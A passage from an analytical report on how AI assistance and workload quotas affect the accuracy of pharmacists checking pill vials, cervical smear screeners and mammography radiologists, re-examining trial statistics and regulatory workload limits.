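Either way, the AI advice saved little time on pill checks. In the hospital experiment by Liu and colleagues, AI saved more than a minute per prescription, partly because the software fetched package-insert text that pharmacists would otherwise have looked up. Pill checks require no such lookup, so an employer who raised the quota expecting a similar saving would mostly be cutting the time spent on the check itself.

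### Where pharmacists looked

The researchers also tracked the pharmacists' eyes through their webcams and reported the results in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. Without AI, pharmacists usually looked first at the reference image, and they looked last at the vial two-thirds of the time. With either AI display, they looked first at the AI's marks in about 42% of checks. With the uncertainty display, they looked last at the histogram half the time and at the vial a quarter of the time.

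Despite this apparent deference, the pharmacists kept examining the pills. They looked at the vial for a median of 0.80 seconds per check both without AI and when its advice was a plain mark, and for 0.92 seconds when the advice showed uncertainty. They also looked for longer when the advice was wrong, at 1.30 seconds compared with 0.81. This is weak evidence that they could sense bad advice, because 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations were to reject a correct vial, and they probably spent most of the extra time looking for a mismatch that wasn't there. The average is little guide to how they checked the two misfills that the AI approved.

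*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 experiment with chest X-rays, found something similar. When the AI was wrong, people who were shown explanations they could verify spent longer looking at the X-ray and were less likely to accept the advice without checking it. The pill histogram gives pharmacists less to verify because it shows the model's confidence but not the reasons for its answer.

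The two Michigan papers recommend different displays based on the same 30 people. The eye-tracking paper favours the plain display because the histogram may overload pharmacists, while the main trial favours the histogram because it helped them catch more misfills. Neither recommendation seems secure, because the groups were so small.

### Trust

At the end of the session, pharmacists who had seen the histogram rated their trust in the AI higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.04, on a one-tailed test). Over the whole session, their trust averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 70 for the other group, but this difference was not significant. In both groups, trust fell more after an AI error than it rose after a correct recommendation.

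One result counts against using trust ratings as a stand-in for behaviour. When the AI correctly rejected a misfill, pharmacists who saw the histogram trusted it less afterwards. Kim and colleagues think this is because 16 of the 22 histograms in those cases showed a wide spread of colours. Yet these pharmacists followed the advice 96% of the time, more often than the plain-display group, whose trust went up. A checker can apparently trust a tool less and still act correctly on its advice, perhaps because doubt prompts a second look. One participant said that when the plot turned red and yellow, "I slowed down, which could be helpful".

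### Advice before or after the decision

If people anchor on an AI's advice, an obvious fix is to have them decide before they see it. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 pharmacists in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. Each pharmacist made 100 checks without AI, 100 with the advice on screen from the start, and 100 in which a message prompted them to confirm or change their decision only if the AI disagreed with it.

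The paper covers trust but not accuracy. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah (2024), accuracy and reaction time were also primary outcomes, and the registry posted results in November 2025. The registration also said that AI support for this check "does not exist in practice", so all of these experiments concern a prototype.

Pharmacists' trust in the AI fell by 18 points out of 100 when it interrupted to challenge a vial they had correctly accepted, compared with 16 when the same kind of wrong advice was on screen from the start. Kim and colleagues conclude that false interruptions could leave experts too sceptical of the AI.

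The published counts cast doubt on this. Under the study design, each of the 50 pharmacists checked 16 correct vials that the AI wrongly rejected, for a total of 800. But for the condition that showed the advice from the start, the results table lists only 76 such cases. It also lists 800 cases where the AI missed a misfill, although the design allowed at most 250. The labels for these two kinds of error appear to be swapped. If so, pharmacists lost the most trust after the AI approved a wrong drug, which would be a more sensible reaction.

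Correcting the labels would also make the table useful evidence about accuracy. In the block where the AI gave advice only when it disagreed, pharmacists made their first decision unaided. They initially approved 95 of the 1,045 misfills that the AI caught (9%), but 22 of the 90 that it missed (24%). Pharmacists would therefore tend to make mistakes on the same pills that the model gets wrong, which is plausible because 93% of the model's errors confused pills of the same colour and shape. If so, pharmacists' checks are least reliable on the errors that the AI lets through.

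It would also change how to read the main trial. The 24% is close to the 23.3% of AI-approved misfills that pharmacists missed with the plain display, so perhaps those two vials were hard and the AI misled nobody. But this depends on a guess about the labels and on only 90 judgments, left after the researchers dropped the most extreme changes in trust.

### Net benefit at the model's real accuracy

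Whether AI advice reduces misses overall depends on how often the AI itself approves a misfill. Call that share q. With the plain display, pharmacists in the main trial missed 8.2% of misfills after good advice and 23.3% after bad advice, so their overall miss rate was:

8.2% × (1 − q) + 23.3% × q

In the trial q was 2 in 24, which gives the 9.5% above. The miss rate returns to the unaided 18.8% only when q reaches about 70%, so by this estimate the AI could approve most misfills and still help. But the 23.3% comes from only 30 judgments. If pharmacists instead approved every misfill that the AI approved, the break-even point would fall to about 12%. With the uncertainty display there is no break-even point, because even after bad advice pharmacists missed slightly fewer misfills than they did unaided, though this conclusion also rests on just two vials.

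The real model's accuracy of 98.46% doesn't reveal q directly, since it is the share of all photographs that the model identifies correctly. To approve a misfill, the model must mistake the wrong pill for the one on the prescription. Suppose that it errs on 1.54% of misfills and that each of those errors leads to an approval. Suppose also that it wrongly rejects 1.54% of correct vials. For 10,000 vials of which 1% are misfilled, the trial's rates then give:

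| | Misfills approved, out of 100 | Correct vials rejected, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18.8 | 535 |
| Plain marks | 8.4 | 107 |
| Marks with uncertainty | 4.1 | 596 |

Either display cuts the number of escaped errors by more than half. The histogram prevents about four more than the plain marks do, but it also leads to about 490 more unnecessary rejections, or more than 100 for each additional misfill caught. If each one took a minute to sort out, that would be about eight hours of work. A hospital with spare staff might gladly accept the extra work to avoid giving four patients the wrong drug. In a pharmacy that scores its staff on finished vials, pharmacists would have a strong reason to ignore the histogram.

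At this level of accuracy, the greater danger is that pharmacists overrule correct warnings. With the plain display, 8 of the 8.4 escaped errors are misfills that the AI correctly flagged and the pharmacist accepted. The other 0.4 are misfills that the AI wrongly approved. On the same assumptions, the AI acting alone would let through 1.5 misfills, but it would also reject 152 correct vials, which somebody would have to sort out.

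### When errors are rare

The calculation assumes that pharmacists would behave in a real pharmacy as they did in the trial, which is doubtful. In the trial, one vial in four was misfilled, and the AI approved a misfill once in 50 checks. Under the assumptions in the table, it would approve one about once in 6,500 checks. The average American community pharmacy filled about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, so its staff would see one of these errors roughly every five weeks, between thousands of correct approvals. Both the low-prevalence effect and the long run of good advice could make them look less carefully.

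After every check, pharmacists in the trial also learned whether their decision was right and whether the vial was correctly filled. In real work, pharmacists get no such feedback unless an employer arranges it, for instance by planting errors. The feedback repeatedly showed participants that misfills were common and that the AI made mistakes, which probably kept them alert.

If these differences led pharmacists to approve everything the AI approved, escaped errors with the plain display would rise only from 8.4 to 9.6, because a model this accurate approves few misfills. Pharmacists would catch none of the misfills the AI missed, but patients would still be better off than with no AI.

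Warnings are the weaker point because, as with the prescription alerts, a smaller share of them would be genuine when errors are rare. In the 10,000-vial example, 39% would be genuine, compared with 58% in the trial. If the false warnings led pharmacists to overrule 19% of the genuine ones instead of 8%, the benefit over unaided checking would disappear. The comparison may not turn out that badly, since the unaided figure also comes from a test with many errors and would probably get worse in real work too. Kim and colleagues also suggest that errors by a highly accurate AI might be more surprising and so more noticeable. That seems right, but only for errors that pharmacists eventually discover.

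### Adding a quota

None of these trials timed pharmacists against a target or scored them on speed. In the main trial, pharmacists received a flat $150 and had up to 60 minutes for each set of 100 checks, an average of 36 seconds per vial. Everyone finished within the limit.

A quota would probably do the most harm where the pharmacist and the AI disagree. Those checks already take the longest when the AI is wrong, and the histogram seems to help by making people pause. A target for finished vials penalises both pauses and rejections. Pharmacists in a hurry might approve vials that the AI had correctly flagged, which is the kind of miss that dominates the calculation above. They might equally rely more on the AI and accept its warnings without looking, and the quota would then reduce misses but increase false alarms.

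An experiment could test how monitoring and quotas affect the errors pharmacists catch by keeping the same vials and displays and adding an hourly target with a running score on the screen. The target might be a quarter faster than each pharmacist's pace in a practice session, with part of the payment depending on meeting it. Another group would get the same time per vial but no score, to separate the effect of hurrying from that of monitoring. Both conditions would need a version without AI. The researchers would also have to stop telling participants the right answer after each check and make misfills much rarer.

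The trial would need to be far larger than the existing ones. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of AI-approved misfills that pharmacists miss, it would need about 290 judgments per group at the usual statistical standards. If each pharmacist checked two of these misfills, each group would need nearly 150 pharmacists, ten times as many as in the Michigan trial.

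## Cervical smear screening: machine-selected images and faster human review

Since 2003, cervical screening laboratories have used machines to select the images their screeners look at, and American law requires them to count the slides each person examines. In one laboratory, three screeners worked at their usual speed and then faster, while colleagues rechecked every slide. Unlike the Michigan pill trials, this study pressured people to hurry when they already had a machine's help.

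### Twenty-two fields of view

For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, looks for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. Most slides have none. A pathologist reviews the slides the screener finds suspicious, but apart from a quality-control sample, usually nobody looks again at the ones the screener calls normal, so for most women the screener is the only person who checks the slide.

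*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes how the ThinPrep Imaging System, now sold by Hologic, scans a slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to check. The system chooses them by the size and staining of the cell nuclei and by how much of each cell the nucleus fills. The screener can report the slide as negative if they see nothing abnormal in any of the 22 fields, but if they see something abnormal in even one, they must examine the whole slide, which is called a full manual review. A rival machine, FocalPoint, works the same way with 10 fields.

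A screener can miss an abnormal slide because the machine didn't select the abnormal cells, or because the screener viewed them and didn't flag them. In an earlier trial that Elsheikh and colleagues cite, most missed slides had abnormal cells in at least one of the 22 fields the machine had shown the screener.

### From 100 slides a day to 200

In November 1987 a Wall Street Journal investigation headlined "Lax Laboratories" reported that laboratory errors were causing the Pap test to miss much cervical cancer (cited in Birdsong, 2012). The following year Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments. Rules under that law allow a screener at most 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. The number came from expert opinion, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation (Gutierrez, 2016). Supervisors must also set a personal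 limit for each screener and reassess it every six months. Under the rule, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target" (quoted in Roberson, 2012).

When the FDA approved the ThinPrep imager in 2003, it set a limit of 200 slides a day. FocalPoint's limit, set five years later, was 170, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, describes how the FDA arrived at these numbers. The manufacturers' trials recorded how many slides each screener examined and how many hours they worked. The FDA excluded workdays of under four hours and screeners whose accuracy fell. It then took an hourly rate near the top of the remaining range and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

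Few of the screeners worked close to eight hours a day. In the ThinPrep trial, six of the eight averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours, according to a presentation by Elsheikh, the pathologist who led the 2010 study. The trial's highest daily figure, 320 slides, was an hourly rate of 40 multiplied by eight. The highest individual average, 230 slides a day, was for someone who screened for 4.2 hours and would have examined about 120 slides in that time. In the FocalPoint trial, no screener averaged more than five hours a day.

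Faison argues that extrapolation is acceptable for setting an upper limit, but not for deciding what to expect of people every day. This is partly right, since a legal limit has to allow for the fastest competent screener. But people tire, and the trials mostly didn't observe hours five to eight. Leaving out screeners whose accuracy fell also removed the evidence most needed to set a safe limit.

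Screeners in the trial also had less to do than in ordinary work. They didn't check patients' details on the computer, and the FDA didn't let them look outside the selected fields, because that would have made the machine seem more accurate than it was. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the computer takes 91 seconds in a real laboratory. At 200 slides in eight hours, a screener has 144 seconds per slide, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides, a screener has 8.9 seconds per field.

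### Three screeners in Indianapolis

Elsheikh and colleagues studied how fast screeners could work with the ThinPrep imager before their accuracy suffered. They worked at PA Labs in Indianapolis, which employed ten screeners and processed about 90,000 Pap tests a year. They picked three screeners, one slow, one average and one fast, with 2.5 to 18.5 years of experience. Over eight weeks the three examined 9,667 slides and did no other work. The laboratory's other screeners rechecked every slide.

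For the first three weeks, the screeners kept to their usual speed. For the next three, the researchers encouraged them to go as fast as they felt was safe. For the last two, each screener had a personal target about 15% above their average for the previous three weeks. The researchers told them the target was an expectation, not a quota, and that they didn't have to reach any minimum.

From the first phase to the last, screeners' average pace rose from 88 to 118 slides a day, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. The share of slides they reviewed in full fell from 25.2% to 20.1%. The published false-negative fraction, which compares the missed slides found on rechecking with the number of abnormal slides, rose from 3.8% to 7.0% (P = .08).

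In interviews four days after the study ended, the screeners said they had sped up by no longer checking just outside the edges of the 22 fields, which the laboratory normally encouraged. They had also ignored subtle signs that would usually have prompted a full review, and stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. Occasionally they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

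The screeners set themselves a quota despite what the researchers had told them, and two used a timer to keep up with it. They said their main task had become getting through slides, and that they thought less about patients and felt guilty about it. They were comfortable with the first phase but didn't think they could keep up the later pace routinely.

These interviews suggest that a target can act as a quota even when management says it isn't one. They also match what pharmacists told investigators about CVS, where people dropped the checks that nobody counted.

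The design can't show how much of the change came from the faster pace. No comparison group stayed at the old speed, and all three screeners went through the phases in the same order. Weeks of repetitive work or a different mix of patients could also have affected the results. The screeners knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful, as Elsheikh and colleagues acknowledge. The first and last phases each included only 24 slides with high-grade lesions, the most serious precancerous changes, which is too few to show whether speed affected their detection.

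### Recounting the abnormal slides

The published tables also disagree about how many abnormal slides there were in the last phase. The three screeners' individual totals add up to 267 out of 3,107 slides, or 8.6%. The table of combined results gives 300, which would be 9.7%, but prints 8.3% next to it. The totals for the first phase agree. Recalculating from the raw counts, with the same type of significance test that the researchers used, gives:

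| | First phase | Last phase, if 267 is right | Last phase, if 300 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides screened | 2,795 | 3,107 | 3,107 |
| Abnormal slides | 291 (10.4%) | 267 (8.6%) | 300 (9.7%) |
| P value for the fall | | .02 | .33 |
| Misses found on rechecking | 11 | 21 | 21 |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| P value for the rise | | .04 | .08 |

Both changes are statistically significant with a count of 267, but chance could explain either of them with a count of 300. The published abstract reports the fall in abnormal findings as P < .001, which neither count supports.

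It isn't clear which total is correct. The separate counts of atypical, low-grade and high-grade slides add up to 268, one too many for a total of 267. But the percentages printed for the last phase would be about right for 3,600 slides, so the mistake may be in the number of slides. In that case the fall would be significant after all.

Rechecking found 3.9 misses per thousand slides screened in the first phase and 6.8 in the last. These rates don't depend on the disputed total. The rise is large, but there were so few misses that chance alone would produce a difference this big about one time in seven.

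Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening finds only 30% of missed slides. If so, the 11 and 21 misses found represent about 37 and 70 actual misses, and the true miss rate rose from roughly 11% to about 20%. They therefore tripled the number of misses and reported that the rise became highly significant (P < .01). But tripling the counts adds no new observations, so the original P value of .08 is a better guide to how easily chance could explain the rise.

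Gill (2012) shows how misleading such figures can be. A laboratory can record a false-negative rate of about 5% if its screeners catch 90% of abnormal slides and its rechecks find half of the rest, but also if its screeners catch only 70% and its rechecks find an eighth of the rest. In Indianapolis, the recheckers had about a third more slides to review each day by the last phase. If they hurried too, the study understates the rise in misses.

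Tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, give some idea of which findings screeners stopped reporting. Among slides they called atypical, the mildest abnormal category, the share with high-risk HPV rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Elsheikh and colleagues take this as a sign that screeners had raised their threshold and were reporting only the clearer cases, which seems right. By the printed counts, atypical slides with the virus stayed at about 32 or 33 per thousand screened, while those without a positive result fell from 35 to 24. So most of the atypical findings that disappeared were probably in women at lower risk, and the harm may have been smaller than the overall fall suggests.

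Levi and colleagues repeated the design in a second study, with three screeners using FocalPoint at another laboratory. According to Elsheikh's presentation, the pace rose from 77 slides a day to 114, full reviews fell from 38% to 19%, and the share of slides reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The presentation gives the false-negative fraction as 1% before and 6.9% after, but lists the change as 60%, so at least one of those figures is wrong. The agreement between the two studies makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out the other problems, because the second study had the same fixed order and Elsheikh co-authored both.

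These screeners probably missed more when they hurried, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The best evidence is that they did fewer full reviews and themselves reported which checks they had dropped.

### Counting in half slides

A loophole in the original limit of 200 slides let laboratories count each slide once, whether the screener looked at only 22 fields or also examined the whole slide. A screener who fully reviewed 100 of the 200 slides would do a full day's manual work and also look at the 22 fields on each of the other 100.

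The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* closed a gap in the workload rules in 2010. A slide now counts as 0.5 units if the screener looks only at the selected fields, 1 if the screener reviews the full slide manually, and 1.5 if the screener does both. The daily maximum is 100 units. The notice repeats that nobody should treat the maximum as a performance target.

Faison explains the reasoning behind the weights. A hundred manual slides in an eight-hour day is 4.8 minutes each. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides needed a full review. At that rate, 44 of 200 slides would need one, taking 211 minutes. That leaves 269 minutes for checking the fields on all 200 slides, or about 1.35 minutes each. On this basis, a slide that needed only the field check would count as 0.28 units, and one that also needed a full review would count as 1.28. The FDA rounded these up to 0.5 and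 1.5, which are simpler and more cautious.

The American Society of Cytopathology thought the limit was still far too high. In 2011 a task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 units a day, with at most seven hours of screening. Elsheikh (2015) stresses that the 70-unit ceiling applies to the laboratory's average, not to each person, so a fast screener could exceed it.

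For a screener who gives a full review to 20% of slides, the limits work out like this:

| Daily limit | Slides | Fields only | Fields and full review | Minutes per slide over seven hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 slides (ThinPrep, 2003) | 200 | 160 | 40 | 2.1 |
| 100 units (FDA, 2010) | 142 | 114 | 28 | 3.0 |
| 70 units (professional society, 2011) | 100 | 80 | 20 | 4.2 |

The same calculation gives about 66 units a day for the Indianapolis screeners in the first phase and 83 in the last. The FocalPoint screeners went from about 67 to 79. If the faster pace caused the extra misses, it did so at workloads well within the legal limit of 100 units a day.

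Counting in units creates a new problem, because screeners under pressure to finish more slides can stay within the law by doing fewer full reviews. The legal limit is 142 slides when 20% get a full review, but 166 when 10% do. The society therefore also recommended that screeners fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the percentage that turn out to be abnormal, whichever is higher.

In 2016, Gutierrez described another idea, an FDA proposal for the imaging software to calculate personal weights for each screener. The software would start from the median time for a full manual review and update the weights every few weeks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had timed 102 screeners and found that this median was close to the time implied by the 100-slide limit. If the weights depended only on speed, a screener who rushed would be allowed to review more slides. The FDA still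 used the fixed weights when it authorised an AI system in 2024.

### The pace that kept the machine's benefit

The imager can improve detection if screeners have enough time. Elsheikh (2015) describes a review he published with Andrew Renshaw, another author of the Indianapolis study. It covered research comparing the ThinPrep imager with manual screening. The imager consistently helped screeners find more high-grade lesions at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above 103. Below 60, workload made no difference to accuracy.

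If 20% of slides get a full review, 103 slides count as 72 units, almost exactly the society's limit. But the review of studies compared different laboratories, which may also have differed in staff, patients and training. The cut-off of 103 depends on which studies were available, so screeners who do 110 slides may be no worse than those who do 100.

The finding still fits the simple explanation that the machine saves screeners the work of searching the whole slide, and that at a moderate pace they can spend some of the saved time looking harder at the suspicious cells. As with pharmacists, whether screeners keep the time that AI saves them depends on the quota.

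Most laboratories weren't near the legal limit. In a 2010 survey of 31 laboratories that Elsheikh presents, all the hospital laboratories averaged under 100 slides per screener per day, and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120. Most large commercial laboratories didn't take part, and they may well have the highest targets. Elsheikh (2015) writes that some laboratories set individual "expectations" for productivity, which are not usually considered illegal because they aren't a fixed daily minimum.

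### A gallery chosen by AI

Hologic's newer product, the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, replaces the microscope for most slides. It photographs the whole slide, and a neural network picks out the cells that look most relevant. The screener sees them on a monitor as a gallery of 30 small images, with another 30 available, and can also zoom in anywhere on the slide. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions for use, tells screeners to look at the entire gallery, because the images are not ranked by priority, and to examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are still unsure.

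The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts each AI case as half a slide, so the maximum is 200 a day. An abnormal case still counts as half a slide unless the screener goes back to the glass slide, whereas every abnormal slide on the older imager needs a full review and counts as 1.5. A screener who would have had to stop at 142 slides with the older imager can now review up to 200. Hologic, the system's maker, advertises the half-slide count as an increase in "workload potential" on its web page *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*.

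The evidence on accuracy is better than it was for the first imager. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, 12 pairs of screeners and pathologists at four laboratories reviewed a total of 1,994 slides by hand, with the ThinPrep imager and with the AI. An expert panel decided the correct diagnosis. The pairs identified 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers with the AI, 77.9% with the imager and 74.0% by hand. They also raised more false alarms with the AI, wrongly reporting a high-grade lesion or cancer on 5.2% of slides without one, compared with 2.8% by hand.

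Much of the gain came from grading slides more accurately. The pairs called 3.0% of high-grade slides completely normal both with the AI and by hand. They called 8.3% of all abnormal slides completely normal with the AI and 9.9% by hand, a difference that chance could explain. Results varied by laboratory, and at one of the four the share of abnormal slides caught fell from 93.2% to 87.7%. Everyone used the AI last, after seeing the same slides twice, which may have helped a little even though the rounds were at least two weeks apart. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, so this trial, like the pill trials, did not reproduce how rare problems are in real work.

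The argument that a fast pace is safe is based on a comparison of the 12 screeners, whose median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. Their speed had almost no relation to the share of abnormal slides they caught. The fastest caught 92.3%, and the slowest caught 98.0% but raised far more false alarms. The FDA's summary concludes that review time did not appear to affect performance.

This doesn't show what would happen if an employer told the slower screeners to speed up. People who choose to work quickly may be unusually skilled, which could hide the effect of haste on their accuracy. In Indianapolis, by contrast, the same people changed speed. The AI trial also measured single cases rather than full days, because the screeners weren't working on it full time. The daily limit is therefore an extrapolation, as it was in 2003.

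A workload of 200 cases a day is at least more realistic. At 100 seconds per case, about the middle of the range, 200 cases would take 5.6 hours. Some cases take much longer than the median, and the estimate leaves out other duties, but a screener could plausibly finish them in a day.

### Accuracy at the new pace

Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, compared the AI system with the older imager on 1,500 consecutive cases at ProPath, a large laboratory in Dallas. Two of the researchers worked for Hologic. The average review, including the pathologist's time, took 70 seconds with the AI and 138 with the imager.

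Of 87 cases that the laboratory had originally reported as abnormal, reviewers identified 74 with the AI and 66 with the imager, but the difference was not significant. Of 1,402 cases originally reported as negative, they classified 112 as something other than negative with the AI and 54 with the imager. Murphy and colleagues suggest that some of the extra calls came from inexperience with the system. Some could also be real abnormalities that the laboratory had missed, since the study judged calls against the original reports and had no biopsy results.

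ProPath switched to the AI system in August 2024. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers 512,177 cases from before and after the switch. One author also worked for Hologic. The average screener went from 74.5 cases a day to 94.7, and the number of screeners needed on a typical day fell from 10.4 to 8.1. For eight screeners who worked throughout, the paper reports an average increase of 53.5%, which is the mean of their individual percentage increases. Their combined daily caseload rose by 41%. Four of the eight were new to the job and would probably have become faster anyway.

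The share of cases reported as abnormal rose from 4.9% to 6.4%. This is encouraging, because in Indianapolis the share had fallen as the pace went up. The rise suggests that the AI made the work quicker and that screeners weren't simply ignoring doubtful cells. But the extra findings may include false alarms, as in Murphy and colleagues' experiment, and Weatherhead and colleagues had no biopsies to check them against. They conclude that efficiency improved without compromising diagnostic performance, but the number of abnormal reports can't show that diagnostic performance was maintained.

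The laboratory also had a second reviewer recheck 65,060 cases for quality control. Comparing the misses those rechecks found before and after the switch would be a better test. Even that wouldn't show whether the legal limit is safe, because the busiest of the eight screeners averaged only 122.5 cases a day.

AI help also made reading smears faster and more accurate in a randomised trial at four centres in China, summarised in ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026). Four non-expert readers caught 85.7% of abnormal cases with AI help and 71.3% without. But like the hospital pharmacists who reviewed prescriptions with AI, they worked at their own pace, so the trial doesn't show how much faster an employer could safely make them work.

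### England's estimate and New York's proposal

British screening programmes may soon adopt the technology. *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the Institute of Biomedical Science, a professional body, reports a model of what the Genius system could save the National Health Service. For 479,125 slides a year in England, staff time for review and reporting would fall by 69%, from 103,151 hours to 31,842. The time per slide would fall from 12.9 minutes to 4.0.

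The model assumes that the AI system is as accurate as manual microscopy, so its results can't be evidence of that accuracy. It also leaves out scanning and training time, and its result depends heavily on the assumed review times. The English figures don't transfer easily to American laboratories, because England tests samples for HPV first and mostly sends only the positive ones to a screener. English screeners therefore see a higher proportion of abnormal slides, which may help them stay alert.

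IBMS recommends using the saved hours for complex cases, training and quality checks, and warns that they should not automatically lead to job cuts. Following this advice would leave screeners some of the spare time that seems to have mattered with the older imager. Scotland has approved the technology in principle, provided a local trial shows it is no less accurate than current practice. The UK's screening committee is still assessing it.

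New York currently lets screeners examine up to 80 cervical slides a day, fewer than the federal limit. A laboratory director can raise this to 96 for a particular screener, based on experience, documented accuracy and test results. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone and removing the rule on individual exceptions. If AI cases count as half a slide, as they do under the federal rule, the maximum would rise from 160 to 200 AI cases a day.

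The proposal keeps some protections. The limit would be for eight hours of examining slides, so someone who screens for six could do at most 75 units. Directors would still have to set a personal limit for each screener and review it every six months, or every three months during the first year with a new device. Laboratories would still have to recheck 10% of the slides that cytotechnologists call negative. If laboratories recorded each screener's daily pace and the misses found in rechecks, New York could learn whether the higher limit lets more abnormal slides through.

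## Radiologists: faster reading and AI-supported mammography

The strongest evidence that AI can cut checkers' workload without making them miss more disease comes from breast screening in Sweden. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI did a little over half the usual number of readings and found a larger share of the cancers. But the trial saved time by giving most mammograms (X-rays of the breast) one reader instead of two, whereas the screeners in Indianapolis had spent less time on each smear.

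### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In the Skåne region, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting. The radiologists then clear the woman or recall her for more tests. A meta-analysis cited by the trial's researchers estimated that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries have too few radiologists.

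In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the MASAI trial, which used AI to decide which examinations needed a second reader. A computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists first looked at the images without the marks.

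The interim results cover about 40,000 women in each group. In the AI group, the cancers were heavily concentrated at the top of the scale:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores, although this can encourage automation bias. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. The risk is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, whom the score has primed to find nothing. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harm, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time.

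### Cancers found and cancers missed

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They are a better measure of missed errors than the pharmacies' incident reports, because the cancer eventually shows up whether or not anybody notices or admits a mistake. Not all of them are errors, though. In earlier studies that re-examined the mammograms, only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening.

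*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the full results. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading (p = .031). The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = .41).

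The researchers decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI narrowly met this standard.

The gap in miss rates probably makes the AI look better than it is. Radiologists in the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers seem to be ones that would not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for a growth that would never have done harm. At the interim stage, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. But the AI group later had fewer invasive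 interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which suggests that at least some of the early detections were useful.

All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and the centre did not let anyone with two years or less read alone in the AI group. A clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

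### Fewer readings

At the interim stage, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, a reduction of 36,886 readings, or 44.3%. The AI sent 36,815 examinations to one reader instead of two, which accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

Lång and colleagues describe no target for reading speed, and they did not measure reading times. They estimate that the AI saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour, or 72 seconds per reading. If two radiologists had read every mammogram without AI, they would have had to cut each reading to about 40 seconds to save as much time.

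The MASAI trial supports having fewer readings, but not faster ones. Radiologists in the AI group could take as long as they liked over each mammogram, and they had the AI's score and marks in place of a second reader. A hospital that adopted the AI and also expected 90 readings an hour would be removing the second reader while cutting the first reader's time, and nobody in the trial worked under those conditions.

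Other screening studies with AI have cut the number of readings. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and screening found 4% more cancers. Denmark's AI-assisted programme cut the reading workload by 33.5% and found one more cancer per 1,000 women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

### Reading at twice the speed

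In a small American experiment, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues timed five radiologists reading CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed (p = .032).

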